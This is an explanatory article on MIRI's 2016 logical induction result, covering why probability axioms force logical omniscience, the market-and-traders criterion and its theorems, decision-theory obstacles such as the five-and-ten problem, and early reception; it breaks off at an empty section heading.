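# Logical induction: MIRI's 2016 result and later judgments of its value for AI alignment

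## Why MIRI wanted a theory of uncertainty about mathematics

Logical induction is a mathematical theory of how a reasoner with limited time to think should assign probabilities to claims that logic alone could settle, such as the value of a distant digit of π or the output of a long computer program. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor published it in September 2016 while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. At the time, MIRI worked mainly on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue goals good for people; it now works mainly on policy and public communication. People can judge the result as mathematics, as a contribution to the theory of agents, or as help in making AI systems safe, and may reach a different verdict on each.

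### The agent foundations agenda

MIRI called its research programme agent foundations: the mathematical theory of reasoning and decision by agents, meant to underpin the alignment of advanced AI. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, started from three challenges. Designers must build an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it, they must specify good goals formally, and they must make sure the agent cooperates while they correct their mistakes. The first challenge supplied most of the problems that looked workable at the time:

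- how an agent can model a world that contains the agent itself;
- what it means for a deterministic program to choose the best of several actions, when it will in fact take only one;
- logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows;
- Vingean reflection, the problem of how an agent can trust a successor, or its own later self, whose reasoning it cannot predict in detail.

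Tolerance of programmers' errors and the learning of human values completed the list.

Little of this resembles the machine learning of 2014, and that was deliberate. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that engineers might reach superhuman AI with poorly understood heuristics, but thought it unlikely that anyone could then align such a system. Testing would not be enough, because a capable search process finds solutions its designers never pictured. In their example, a genetic algorithm tasked with producing an oscillator turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. They argued that trusting a system outside the test environment requires knowing exactly what problem it is supposed to solve and why this particular design solves it. Work on the first question could start before there was a design to study.

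MIRI drew an analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described the ideal solution as a search through the tree of all possible moves. Nobody can build the full tree, but the idea of it makes clear what a practical chess program is approximating. MIRI wanted a similar description of the ideal solution for general intelligence.

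The analogy shows that theory can usefully come first, but not that it must. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that application has often preceded theory and that work begun so early might turn out to be irrelevant, but they went ahead because the stakes were so high. They also responded to the complaint that decision theory and logical uncertainty sound like general AI research. They argued that such theory might help people build capable systems of any kind, but would make aligned ones markedly easier to design. They supported this forecast mostly by analogy.

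Logical uncertainty mattered to the agenda partly because other items depended on it. An agent working out the consequences of a plan usually knows the rules but cannot work out everything that follows from them. In 2015 Soares and Fallenstein devoted a report to the topic, *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, and emphasized the example of a system that considers rewriting itself. Such a system has the full text of the new program but still has to guess how the program will behave. They wrote in the abstract, which MIRI reproduced in *New report* (2015), that no satisfactory theory of such guesses existed.

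### Why ordinary probability theory cannot help

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty using the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire. We may know which algorithm it runs but be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss we did not see. This uncertainty is empirical, and we have to look at the coin to remove it. Or we may know everything about the set-up but not have done the calculation, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. We can reduce this second kind of uncertainty by thinking, without observing anything more.

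People often make sensible guesses of the second kind. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan (2016) points out that before trying any divisors, one can put the chance that a large number N is prime at about 1/ln N. For a number near 10^100, that is roughly one in 230, even though the number is either prime or not. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) gives a more everyday example, in which a programmer must choose between two sorting methods, quicksort and mergesort, for a particular dataset. Running both would show which is faster but defeat the purpose of choosing.

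The axioms of probability rule out these guesses. They require that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), because B holds whenever A does. Now let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7.

1. Suppose φ is true. Then it is a truth of arithmetic, with no possible case in which it fails, so every statement implies it. In particular, 1+1=2 implies φ.
2. By the rule, Pr(1+1=2) ≤ Pr(φ).
3. The reasoner is certain that 1+1=2, so Pr(φ) must be 1.
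4. Suppose instead that φ is false. The same steps apply to its negation, and Pr(φ) must be 0.

Assigning a probability of 10% to a claim about a digit of π breaks the probability axioms whether the claim is true or false. The axioms require a probability of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, even from someone who has not computed the digit. The same reasoning applies throughout mathematics, so a perfect Bayesian, whose probabilities obey the axioms exactly, is as sure of every theorem as of 1+1=2. Philosophers call this logical omniscience.

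An obvious fix is to enforce the inequality only after someone has proved that A implies B. Several people have proposed versions of this. Garrabrant and his co-authors observe that it leaves open what the probability should be before the proof is found, which is the only time anyone needs one.

### The Dutch book argument

One could give up the axioms. The main objection is an argument due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, which Pettigrew (2020) sets out clearly in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*. It starts from the premise that if you give X a probability of p, you should be willing to pay anything less than p dollars for a ticket that pays one dollar if X is true and nothing otherwise. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to a reasoner given their probabilities, that together guarantee a loss. For example, someone who gives 60% to rain tomorrow and also 60% to no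 rain will pay 59 cents for a ticket on each, so they spend $1.18 and collect one dollar whatever the weather. Reasoners who obey the axioms can never end up in this position, which is usually considered a strong reason to obey them.

The same test can be applied to the digit. If φ is true, and a reasoner gives it 10% and its negation 90%, the reasoner will pay 89 cents for a ticket on the negation. That ticket pays nothing in any logically possible world, so this single bet is a Dutch book. The bookie only needed to do a calculation that the reasoner had not done. The philosopher Ellery Eells raised this objection in 1990, and it seems decisive against the Dutch book argument as a standard for limited reasoners, because they can be safe only if they know every logical fact the bookie might know.

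Pettigrew's counterexample is a first-year logic student who has learned truth tables and is about to draw one up for Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p. The formula is a logical truth, but it would be odd to call the student irrational for being less than certain of it before filling in the rows. Some philosophers still require ideal reasoners to be logically omniscient. Others question the evidence against that requirement. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, warns that "credence" is a theoretical term, so the data to explain are blunders at chess and remarks such as "I don't know the 12th digit of pi". Neither reply much helps someone who wants a standard that a physical computer could meet.

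In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed keeping the betting argument but changing what counts as a guaranteed loss. Instead of requiring the bookie to win in every logically possible world, as de Finetti did, he required the bookie to win in every world that the reasoner has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. Those worlds may include some that are logically impossible. Under this test, the student no longer faces a guaranteed loss. Pettigrew extends the idea to learning by having each new proof rule out some worlds. But the test alone is very lenient. A reasoner who has ruled out no value for the 87,653rd digit can give a 9 a probability of 99% without facing a guaranteed loss. MIRI's eventual criterion falls between de Finetti's and Hacking's in strictness, because it considers only bookies whose strategies a computer can generate in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some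 fixed power of the size of the task).

### What the earlier theories lacked

I. J. Good had noticed the omniscience problem by 1950 and proposed a looser form of consistency for limited reasoners. A looser rule permits many probability assignments, so a reasoner still needs a way to choose among them. The later work can be read as a search for one.

Under the standard definition, which Haim Gaifman gave in 1964, an assignment of probabilities to the sentences of a formal theory is coherent if it meets two conditions. It gives every theorem probability 1, and when two sentences provably exclude each other, it gives the statement that one or the other is true the sum of their probabilities. Gaifman proved that any coherent assignment amounts to a weighted mixture of all the complete and consistent ways of extending the theory. A coherent reasoner can therefore be uncertain only about sentences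 that the theory can neither prove nor refute. Peano arithmetic, the usual axiom system for the whole numbers, proves the correct output of every program that halts, so a coherent reasoner has no doubts about such outputs. No computer can produce this reasoner's probabilities exactly, though a reasoner might reach coherence after thinking forever.

In 2012 Abram Demski proposed approaching that end point in steps, with an algorithm whose estimates improve over time and converge to a coherent distribution. This is computable, but convergence guarantees nothing about the estimates at any particular step. For example, an algorithm could give 100% both to the claim that a certain program outputs 0 and to the claim that it outputs 1, correct itself only after running the program, and still be coherent in the limit.

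In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues set further requirements. One, which goes back to Gaifman, was that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a universal claim should approach certainty that the claim always holds. They defined a distribution with many attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Demski then proved that no algorithm can approximate it, even given unlimited time. More generally, their result shows that no computable method can converge on beliefs that generalise in this way, avoid extreme probabilities on unproved sentences, and satisfy even a weak form of coherence. Soares and Fallenstein remarked in the agenda that it was not clear which properties were desirable or which were possible.

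### Two half-solutions

By April 2016 MIRI had split the problem in two and solved each part separately. One part was to notice patterns in what is provable. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, consider any program that writes out a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and reaches the nth in time polynomial in n. If all the sentences are theorems, the algorithm's nth estimate for φₙ must tend to 1. If three such programs always produce a trio of which provably exactly one member is true, the three estimates must tend to a sum of 1. Both requirements hold even where the shortest proofs grow faster than exponentially, so the algorithm has to pick up the pattern long before it could check the instances. (The guarantee concerns the number of rounds; a single round may take exponential time or worse.)

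The construction adapts Demski's. It draws programs at random, reads their output as lists of claims, and keeps a list if a bounded search finds no contradiction with the claims already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up among the kept claims. A program that prints only theorems will eventually be drawn and kept. A program whose claims are true nine times in ten is still discarded if the search finds a single contradiction. This may be why the method offers no guarantee about the digits of π. Its inventors saw no reason to expect that it would settle on a probability of 10% for "the 10^100th digit is a 7".

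The other part was learning such frequencies. Garrabrant and six colleagues had made a start in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015). Their test case was a sequence of numbers that grow too fast to compute. Benford's law, a rule about leading digits, suggests that the first digit of these numbers is a 1 about 30% of the time. Their algorithm converges to the right probability on this sequence and on others that look like flips of a biased coin.

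In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) recast the task as learning which forecasters to trust. A predictor consults a panel of forecasters, sees the results of small computations, and has to predict large ones whose results arrive later and later. These delays can prevent the best forecaster from staying ahead. Suppose the forecasters must predict a series of fair coin flips, making one prediction for the first flip, ten for the second, a hundred for the third and so on, and they see each result only after making all their predictions for that flip. The best forecast is always 50%, which gets a squared-error penalty of 0.25 each time. A gambler who always predicts heads with certainty gets a penalty of either 0 or 1. But the latest flip accounts for more than nine tenths of all predictions so far, so whenever it lands heads,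 the gambler's average penalty falls to 0.1 or less and the gambler overtakes the forecaster who says 50%. Tails puts the gambler behind again, so the lead keeps changing forever.

Their algorithm, EvOp, compares forecasters only on a subset of predictions, spaced so that each is made after the previous one's result is known. The gambler then gets only one try per coin and falls behind. EvOp converges to the best possible predictions on any subsequence where some forecaster on the panel already makes them. This result has severe limits. The proof covers only truly random outcomes, and the argument for extending it to deterministic computations is informal. Convergence may be extremely slow, and there is no guarantee at all if no forecaster on the panel is optimal. The three also did not expect EvOp's probabilities to be logically consistent, for instance that those of a claim and its negation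 would sum to about 1.

One method came from the tradition of combining logic with probability and the other from machine learning, and neither helped with the other's task. In *New paper*, MIRI's September 2016 announcement, Soares wrote that each property had been fairly easy to get alone, but that the simple algorithms for the two had "seemed quite incompatible". Logical induction came out of Garrabrant's attempts to get both properties from one algorithm.

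## The 2016 result: what a logical inductor is and what was proved

The algorithm that had both properties works like a stock market. Every sentence of a formal language has a share worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The price of the share is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited money at these prices while risking a limited amount. Their other results follow from this requirement.

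### The criterion

A deductive process is a slow, computable procedure that adds proved sentences to a list day by day. On day n, the list might hold every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner can read the list, but the aim is for it to assign sensible probabilities to sentences long before they appear there.

A market is a computable sequence of prices between 0 and 1, with a price for every sentence on every day. It is like a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day, which the reasoner fills in one column at a time. Recording the prices separates what the reasoner already believes from what it would learn by thinking longer.

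A trader is a strategy that each day buys and sells shares in sentences, in amounts that vary continuously with the prices. One simple trader compares φ with "not not φ", which always has the same truth value. It buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. The number of shares it trades of each equals the price gap in dollars. If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 50, it buys a tenth of a share of φ for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ" for 5. The payoffs of the two holdings cancel out, so the trader gains a cent whether φ is true or false. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write down its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

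Working out whether a trader has made money requires valuing shares in sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues do this with "worlds", each of which labels every sentence true or false. A world is plausible on day n if it obeys the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence on that day's list true. It may still contain contradictions that nobody has found. The trader's cash and shares have a total value in each plausible world. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, are bounded below but not above.

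The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Any market that meets it is a logical inductor.

### Two trades

Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the sentence joins the list of theorems on day 100. By day 99 the trader has spent $49.50, so the position is worth −$49.50 in plausible worlds where the sentence is false and +$49.50 where it is true. From day 100, only the worlds where it is true remain plausible. The position is worth $50 that day and $500 on day 1,000, and it keeps growing without limit. The trader exploits the market because the possible loss never exceeded $49.50. If no proof had ever appeared, the possible loss would have kept growing along with the possible gain, and the trader would not have exploited the market.

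A trader can also profit from sentences that will never be proved or disproved. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the market kept offering those prices, the trader could exploit it by repeating the purchase.

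The criterion allows isolated mistakes. One could take a logical inductor, set every price to zero on day 23, and still have a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited money from one bad day. The criterion rules out mistakes that an efficient trader can keep profiting from.

### Why trades must be continuous

The algorithm sets prices by looking at what traders will do, but traders respond to prices, so suitable prices might not exist. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents", which can be written in arithmetic using a construction of Gödel's. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and buyers profit; otherwise, χ is false and sellers profit. A trader that buys one share at any price below 50 cents and sells one at any other price will trade at every price.

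The continuity rule excludes this trader. A permitted trader might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and shift gradually from buying to selling in between. At exactly 50 cents it does nothing, so a stable price exists. In effect, traders can respond to prices with only limited precision.

Given one such sentence for each day, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 50 cents. If the price were often clearly lower, those sentences would be true and a trader could keep profiting by buying them, or by selling them if it were often clearly higher. According to MIRI, the prices become extremely close to 50 cents and move above and below it so irregularly that no polynomial-time method can predict which side the next price will be on. If the sentences mention 80 cents instead, the price approaches 80 cents.

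Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a brain scanner asking you how likely it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. The claim becomes false if you grow confident of it and true if you doubt it, so you end up very near 80%.

### The algorithm

The construction combines all efficient traders into one and then sets prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

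1. **List the traders.** The algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial and stops the program when it exceeds the time the polynomial allows. A program that runs out of time makes no trades that day. The list includes every efficiently computable trader.
2. **Limit their losses.** Each trader gets copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The algorithm shrinks any trade that could take a copy's losses past its budget in a plausible world.
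3. **Combine them.** The kth trader joins on day k, and its copy with budget b has its trades multiplied by 2^(−k−b). With these weights, the combined trader can never lose more than $2. If any single trader exploits the market, so does one of its copies, and unlimited winnings are still unlimited after multiplication by a fixed weight. The combined trader would then exploit the market too.
4. **Set the prices.** On day n the algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader's trades that day gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

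Such prices exist because any continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point fixed (Brouwer's fixed-point theorem). The cube has one dimension for each sentence the combined trader deals in that day, and each point is a set of prices. The map raises a sentence's price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, but keeps the price between 0 and 1. At a fixed point, the combined trader either doesn't trade a sentence, buys it at $1, or sells it at $0, and it cannot profit in any of these cases. The algorithm tries sets of rational-number prices one after another until it finds one close enough to a fixed point.

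The combined trader then gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or one dollar, over all days. It therefore does not exploit the market, so no efficiently computable trader does.

This construction uses the list of theorems only to determine the traders' budgets. Traders who bet on sentences that turn out to be false run out of money, while those who bet well have more to spend and so influence prices more.

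### Runtime and convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm's runtime as "abysmal". They give no formula for it, since it depends on the order in which the algorithm searches traders and prices. They expect some trade-off between the time spent on each day's prices and the number of days the prices need to settle, but do not work it out.

"Logical Induction" proves one limit that applies to every logical inductor over a theory that can describe computer programs. No computable function can take any sentence and any level below 100%, such as 99%, and give a day after which the sentence's price will stay above that level if the sentence is provable. With such a function, one could decide whether any sentence is provable by running two searches side by side. One search looks for a proof. The other looks for a level and a later day than the function gives for that level, on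 which the price is at or below the level. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds, and if it is not, its price settles somewhere below 100%, so the second succeeds. But no algorithm can decide provability in such a theory.

### What follows from the criterion

Most of the proofs assume that a property fails and then describe an efficient trader who would profit from the failure. One example is the proof of convergence, the result that the price of every sentence approaches a limit. If the price of φ fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one, making at least 20 cents each time. The full proof smooths the two thresholds to keep the trader continuous. It also limits the trader to holding one share, because a trader who bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 before each sale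 would face unlimited losses.

Sentences' prices settle at values that are coherent in Gaifman's sense, with every theorem priced at 1. Demski's 2012 algorithm already achieved this. The more important results concern prices on particular days.

Provability induction applies to any sequence of theorems that a program can write out efficiently, however long their proofs are. The price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1. For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The claim that it does so on input n is easy to write down but can be proved only by running the program. The market still comes to price these claims near 1 as fast as they can be written, even if the runs take ever longer. The trader used to prove this result buys a share whenever the day's sentence costs less than, say, 95 cents, waits for the proof, collects a dollar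 and starts again. It makes at least 5 cents each time and never has more than a dollar at risk. Long proofs slow it down, but it can wait as long as they take.

Similar traders enforce logical relationships. Suppose a program can efficiently list groups of seven sentences in which exactly three are true. The seven prices will eventually add up to about 3, even while nobody knows which three are true. This covers everything that MIRI's earlier notion of inductive coherence required.

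The other half of the old problem was learning frequencies. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if it meets two conditions. A fraction p of the sentences is true, and no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite subsequence with a different fraction. For such a sequence, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p. If the price repeatedly fell well below p, a trader could buy at those times and profit on average.

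The usual illustration is a claim that a particular digit of π is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues use the digit at position Ackermann(n,n), a function that grows so fast that its value at n = 4 has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. The nth digit would not work, because a program can compute it in time polynomial in n, so a trader can know it by day n and the price of the claim has to approach 0 or 1. The claim about the Ackermann(n,n)th digit is also short, but no known method can check it by day n. If these digits are unpredictable to efficient traders, the claim's price on day n approaches 10% as n grows, and moves to 0 or 1 only much later. Nobody has proved that they are unpredictable, and as Yuan notes, it is not even known whether all ten digits appear equally often in π.

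Logical inductors are also calibrated in the sense that if the proportion of true sentences among those priced near 80% converges, it converges to about 80%. The proportion may never converge, for instance if the truth of ten sentences depends on one hard-to-compute digit, that of the next hundred on another, and that of the next thousand on a third. The market can then look badly calibrated for long periods even if every price is reasonable. If an efficient program can determine each result before the next prediction is due, the average error goes to zero.

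Two further results concern a market's prices for claims about itself. The first, the introspection theorem, is that claims such as "the price of φ today is between 0.60 and 0.70" come to have prices near 1 when they are clearly true and near 0 when they are clearly false. The second, self-trust, is very roughly that the market's current probability for φ, given that the price of φ will be above 0.95 on some later day, is at least about 0.95.

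Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explain why self-trust requires more than expecting one's beliefs not to change on average. A reasoner might give φ a probability of 50% and expect to learn the truth tomorrow but then believe the opposite. Its expected future probability is still 50%, but it clearly does not trust its later self. They also contrast self-trust with formal proof. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no sufficiently strong consistent system can prove that whatever it proves is true. Self-trust avoids this obstacle partly because it uses later prices only with limited precision. Given the exact later price of a sentence like χ, one could work out whether χ is true and give it a more accurate probability than that price.

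Nearly all the guarantees about particular days concern long sequences of sentences and don't settle the price of one chosen sentence on one chosen day. In the comments on Yuan's post, Benson-Tilsen explained that if two efficiently listed sequences of hard sentences usually agree in truth value, the market will come to use one to price the other. Mike Shulman replied that he was not sure many of the analogies mathematicians use could be written as two matching lists.

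### The seventeen requirements

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner of this kind, and checked their algorithm against them.

| | Requirement | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A computer can carry out the method | Yes |
| 2 | Beliefs are consistent in the limit | Yes |
| 3 | Beliefs are approximately consistent along the way | Yes |
| 4 | Probabilities follow statistical patterns | Yes |
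| 5 | Probabilities are calibrated | Yes |
| 6 | No extreme probabilities without proof | Yes |
| 7 | Every consistent theory that a program can list gets some probability | Yes |
| 8 | Predictions eventually match Solomonoff's ideal method | Yes |
| 9 | Conditional probabilities roughly obey Bayes' theorem | Yes |
| 10 | Beliefs about one's own beliefs are accurate | Yes |
| 11 | The reasoner trusts its later beliefs | Yes |
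| 12 | Nobody can run a Dutch book in practice | Yes |
| 13 | Seeing all instances of a universal claim leads to certainty (Gaifman inductivity) | No |
| 14 | The method is efficient | No |
| 15 | The reasoner can focus on questions that matter for a decision | No |
| 16 | Questions about impossible situations get sensible answers | Unclear |
| 17 | Old evidence can support a new theory | Unclear |

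They designed the algorithm to meet only requirements 1 and 12, and derived 2 to 11 from the criterion. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of good reasoning. But they accept that people may disagree about how well it meets some requirements, since several hold only in the limit or with errors that shrink slowly. For instance, a price can be 0 or 1 without proof on any particular day, as long as it doesn't settle at either value.

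Because of Sawin and Demski's impossibility result, no better algorithm could add requirement 13 to this list. The consistency of Peano arithmetic illustrates the problem. If arithmetic is consistent, one can prove for each n that no contradiction has a proof of n symbols or fewer, and a logical inductor will come to price these claims near 1. Requirement 13 would then force the price of the general claim, that no contradiction has a proof of any length, to 1 as well. But arithmetic cannot prove the general claim, so the claim's negation always remains true in some plausible world. If the negation's price fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5 and so on, spending no more than a dollar in total on holdings of unlimited value in that world. The price of the general claim must therefore settle below 1. The benefit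 is that one can add any consistent new axiom to a logical inductor by taking conditional probabilities, and the result is again a logical inductor.

The algorithm fails requirement 15 because it has no way to select which sentences to work on. For example, someone who wants to know about Goldbach's conjecture cannot direct it to the relevant sentences.

Requirement 16 concerns questions such as what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. In 1993 a mathematician would have answered that some elliptic curves are not modular. Once the theorem is proved, any statement follows from its negation. A logical inductor may well give sensible conditional probabilities before the proof, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee this.

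The example for requirement 17 is the drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers knew about long before Einstein's theory explained it. A logical inductor finds new patterns in old data, but only by working through every possible efficient strategy, which gives little insight into how to invent a good theory.

### The comparison with Solomonoff induction

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and compare it with Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of prediction. Solomonoff's predictor considers every computable hypothesis about a stream of observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' theorem. No computer can run it, but the idea of weighting many hypotheses by their past accuracy and simplicity is common in statistics and machine learning.

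A logical inductor can also predict observations, if one adds symbols for them that the axioms do not mention. The probability it settles on for any finite string of observations is at least a fixed fraction of the probability Solomonoff's method gives, and for some strings it is higher by an arbitrarily large factor. No computer can calculate these limiting probabilities exactly, although it can calculate the inductor's probabilities for each day.

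Solomonoff's experts predict what will happen next, while a logical inductor's trader may only detect that two prices are inconsistent. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that logical induction would lead to practical methods for logical uncertainty, as Solomonoff's idea had for ordinary prediction. They suggested choosing a narrow subject and a set of very fast traders, then finding nearly stable prices with a standard approximation method such as gradient descent. They had not tried this and left open whether it would work.

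## First verdicts and first applications, 2016–2017

When MIRI announced logical induction in September 2016, Soares thought there was a good chance it would allow progress on questions in decision theory, game theory and self-reference that had long seemed intractable. He was also "cautiously optimistic" that it would improve the theory of counterfactual reasoning, which deals with what would happen if an agent did something it will not in fact do.

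In a footnote, Soares suggested a more direct use in alignment but did not work out the details. Some researchers want AI systems to learn people's preferences by watching their behaviour, and usually model the person as a Bayesian reasoner who maximises some reward. Suppose such a system sees someone make an unforced losing move in chess. A perfect reasoner would have foreseen the loss, so the system may conclude that the player wanted to lose. A logical inductor can be given the rules of chess without having worked out everything that follows from them, which makes it a more realistic model of a human player.

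### MIRI's grades for its own work

In its March 2017 review of the previous year, MIRI (2017) graded its progress in five areas and compared the grades with its predictions.

| Area | 2015 progress | Predicted for 2016 | 2016 progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | Sizable | Sizable | Sizable |
| Decision theory | Modest | Modest | Modest |
| Vingean reflection | Modest | Limited | Modest to strong |
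| Error tolerance | Limited | Modest | Limited |
| Value specification | Limited | Modest | Weak to modest |

Progress on Vingean reflection was a surprise, because MIRI had seen no major advance there since 2012 and had planned to give it less attention. The self-trust results then helped with several "tiling" problems, which concern agents that create successors like themselves. MIRI took this as some evidence that logical uncertainty is central to several puzzles about intelligence. The grade for logical uncertainty also reflects separate work by Vanessa Kosoy, who used complexity theory to define the best feasible approximations to quantities that take too much computation to calculate.

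MIRI made the least progress on error tolerance and value specification, the areas closest to making a system do what people want, even though it had planned to focus on them more. MIRI explained that this work was still at a very early stage and that its researchers had spent much of the second half of 2016 writing up results and proposals. "Logical Induction" was one of those write-ups. Soares later called the time spent on them one of MIRI's main mistakes of the year.

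### The five-and-ten problem

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but doesn't choose actions, so turning it into an agent requires adding a rule for choosing them. The obvious rule is to use the market's prices to estimate the expected payoff given each action, then take the action with the highest estimate. Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* sketched a more elaborate design, in which an agent learns from what earlier agents in a sequence did and from what various traders predicted.

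Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed that the obvious rule can fail on a very easy choice. Every day an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. It should learn to take the $10, but it may never do so:

1. One trader starts with most of the money in the market. It makes conditional bets on the agent's payoff, which lapse if the agent does not take the action in question.
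2. With these bets, the trader holds the market's estimates at $5 if the agent takes the $5 bill and $0 if it takes the $10 bill.
3. The agent compares the two estimates and takes the $5 bill.
4. The agent receives $5, so the trader's bets about the $5 bill were accurate. Its bets about the $10 bill lapse.
5. The trader has lost nothing and does the same the next day. The other traders have too little money to change the estimates.

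The belief that the $10 bill is worth nothing is false, but the agent never takes that bill, so nothing tests the belief. The market still meets the logical induction criterion. A trader who bets against the false belief cannot profit, because the bet is called off when the agent doesn't take the bill.

This argument shows only that some logical inductors lead to bad choices. In the comments, Sam Eisenstat explained that the behaviour of these markets is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to consider the worst case, such as a hostile trader with a lot of money. Eisenstat also noted that the agent in this example can prove what each bill pays, so it would choose correctly if the market always respected the proofs found so far. The example stands in for harder decisions, in which the agent cannot prove what its actions will lead to and has to generalise from experience.

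### Exploration and its limits

A common remedy is to make the agent explore. For example, it could take any action that the market gives a probability below 1%. If the market becomes almost certain that the agent will leave the $10 bill, the agent takes it. The trader's bets about that bill then count, and the trader loses money. The agent ends up taking the $10 on all but about 1% of days. But an agent that makes many decisions might do something disastrous on one of the other days.

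Exploration can also mislead the agent when its payoff depends on predictions about it. In Garrabrant's next example, the agent receives the bill it takes plus $100 times the market's probability that it will take the $5. An agent that reliably took the $5 would get about $105 a day. But the market cannot predict when the agent will explore, so an exploratory choice does not change the probability. Whichever bill the agent usually takes, it finds that the $10 bill pays $5 more. It therefore learns to take the $10 and gets little more than $10 a day.

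This is a version of Newcomb's problem, which philosophers disagree about. Causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, recommends the $10. MIRI was developing a rival theory, functional decision theory, and Garrabrant counted the missed reward as a failure. An exploring agent makes a similar mistake in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this, and both lose the benefits of cooperation.

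### Why the agent needs a prior

In Garrabrant's second obstacle, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss, but a much more powerful predictor does not. The agent again chooses between $5 and $10. If the coin lands heads, the agent also gets up to $100, depending on how confident the predictor is that the agent would have taken the $5 after tails.

The best plan is to take the $10 after heads and the $5 after tails. If the predictor expects this, the agent gets $110 or $5, an average of $57.50. But an agent that has already seen tails gains nothing by taking the $5, and an agent that has seen heads cannot change what it would have done after tails. The agent therefore takes the $10 either way and averages $10. Garrabrant compares this to poker, where it can help to act the same way whatever cards one holds.

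The example bears on whether an agent can trust its later self. Before the toss, the agent would want to commit to the better plan, so it would prefer to replace its own decision rule. A Bayesian agent can avoid this with updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed. Such an agent follows the policy that looks best according to its prior, the probabilities it held before observing anything.

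A logical inductor has no obvious prior to go back to. *Universal Inductors*, from autumn 2016, was an attempt to provide one. A universal inductor assigns probabilities to infinite strings of 0s and 1s whose nth digit records whether the nth basic sentence is true. It starts without any axioms, and a theory such as Peano arithmetic is added by conditioning on what the theory proves. Its probabilities form a proper distribution every day, while those of an ordinary logical inductor need to do so only in the limit. This makes it easier to ask on any given day what the probabilities would be under different assumptions. By April 2017, however, Garrabrant had concluded that universal inductors did not work as a way to combine updateless reasoning with logical uncertainty, and he knew of no other way.

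### The academic reception

Mathematicians and computer scientists took an early interest. In its October newsletter, MIRI (2016) pointed to discussions on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Shtetl-Optimized, and on the n-Category Café, a blog where Yuan had posted. Yuan had been an intern at MIRI in 2013. Critch gave talks on the result at Princeton, Harvard and MIT. In 2017 the shorter paper on logical non-omniscience passed peer review and appeared at TARK, a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge.

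This attention is evidence that the mathematics was good, but not that it would help make AI systems safe. Taylor thought that many machine learning researchers who liked Solomonoff induction would find logical induction interesting, but that those who saw no use for Solomonoff induction would probably feel the same about logical induction.

### Open Philanthropy's 2016 review

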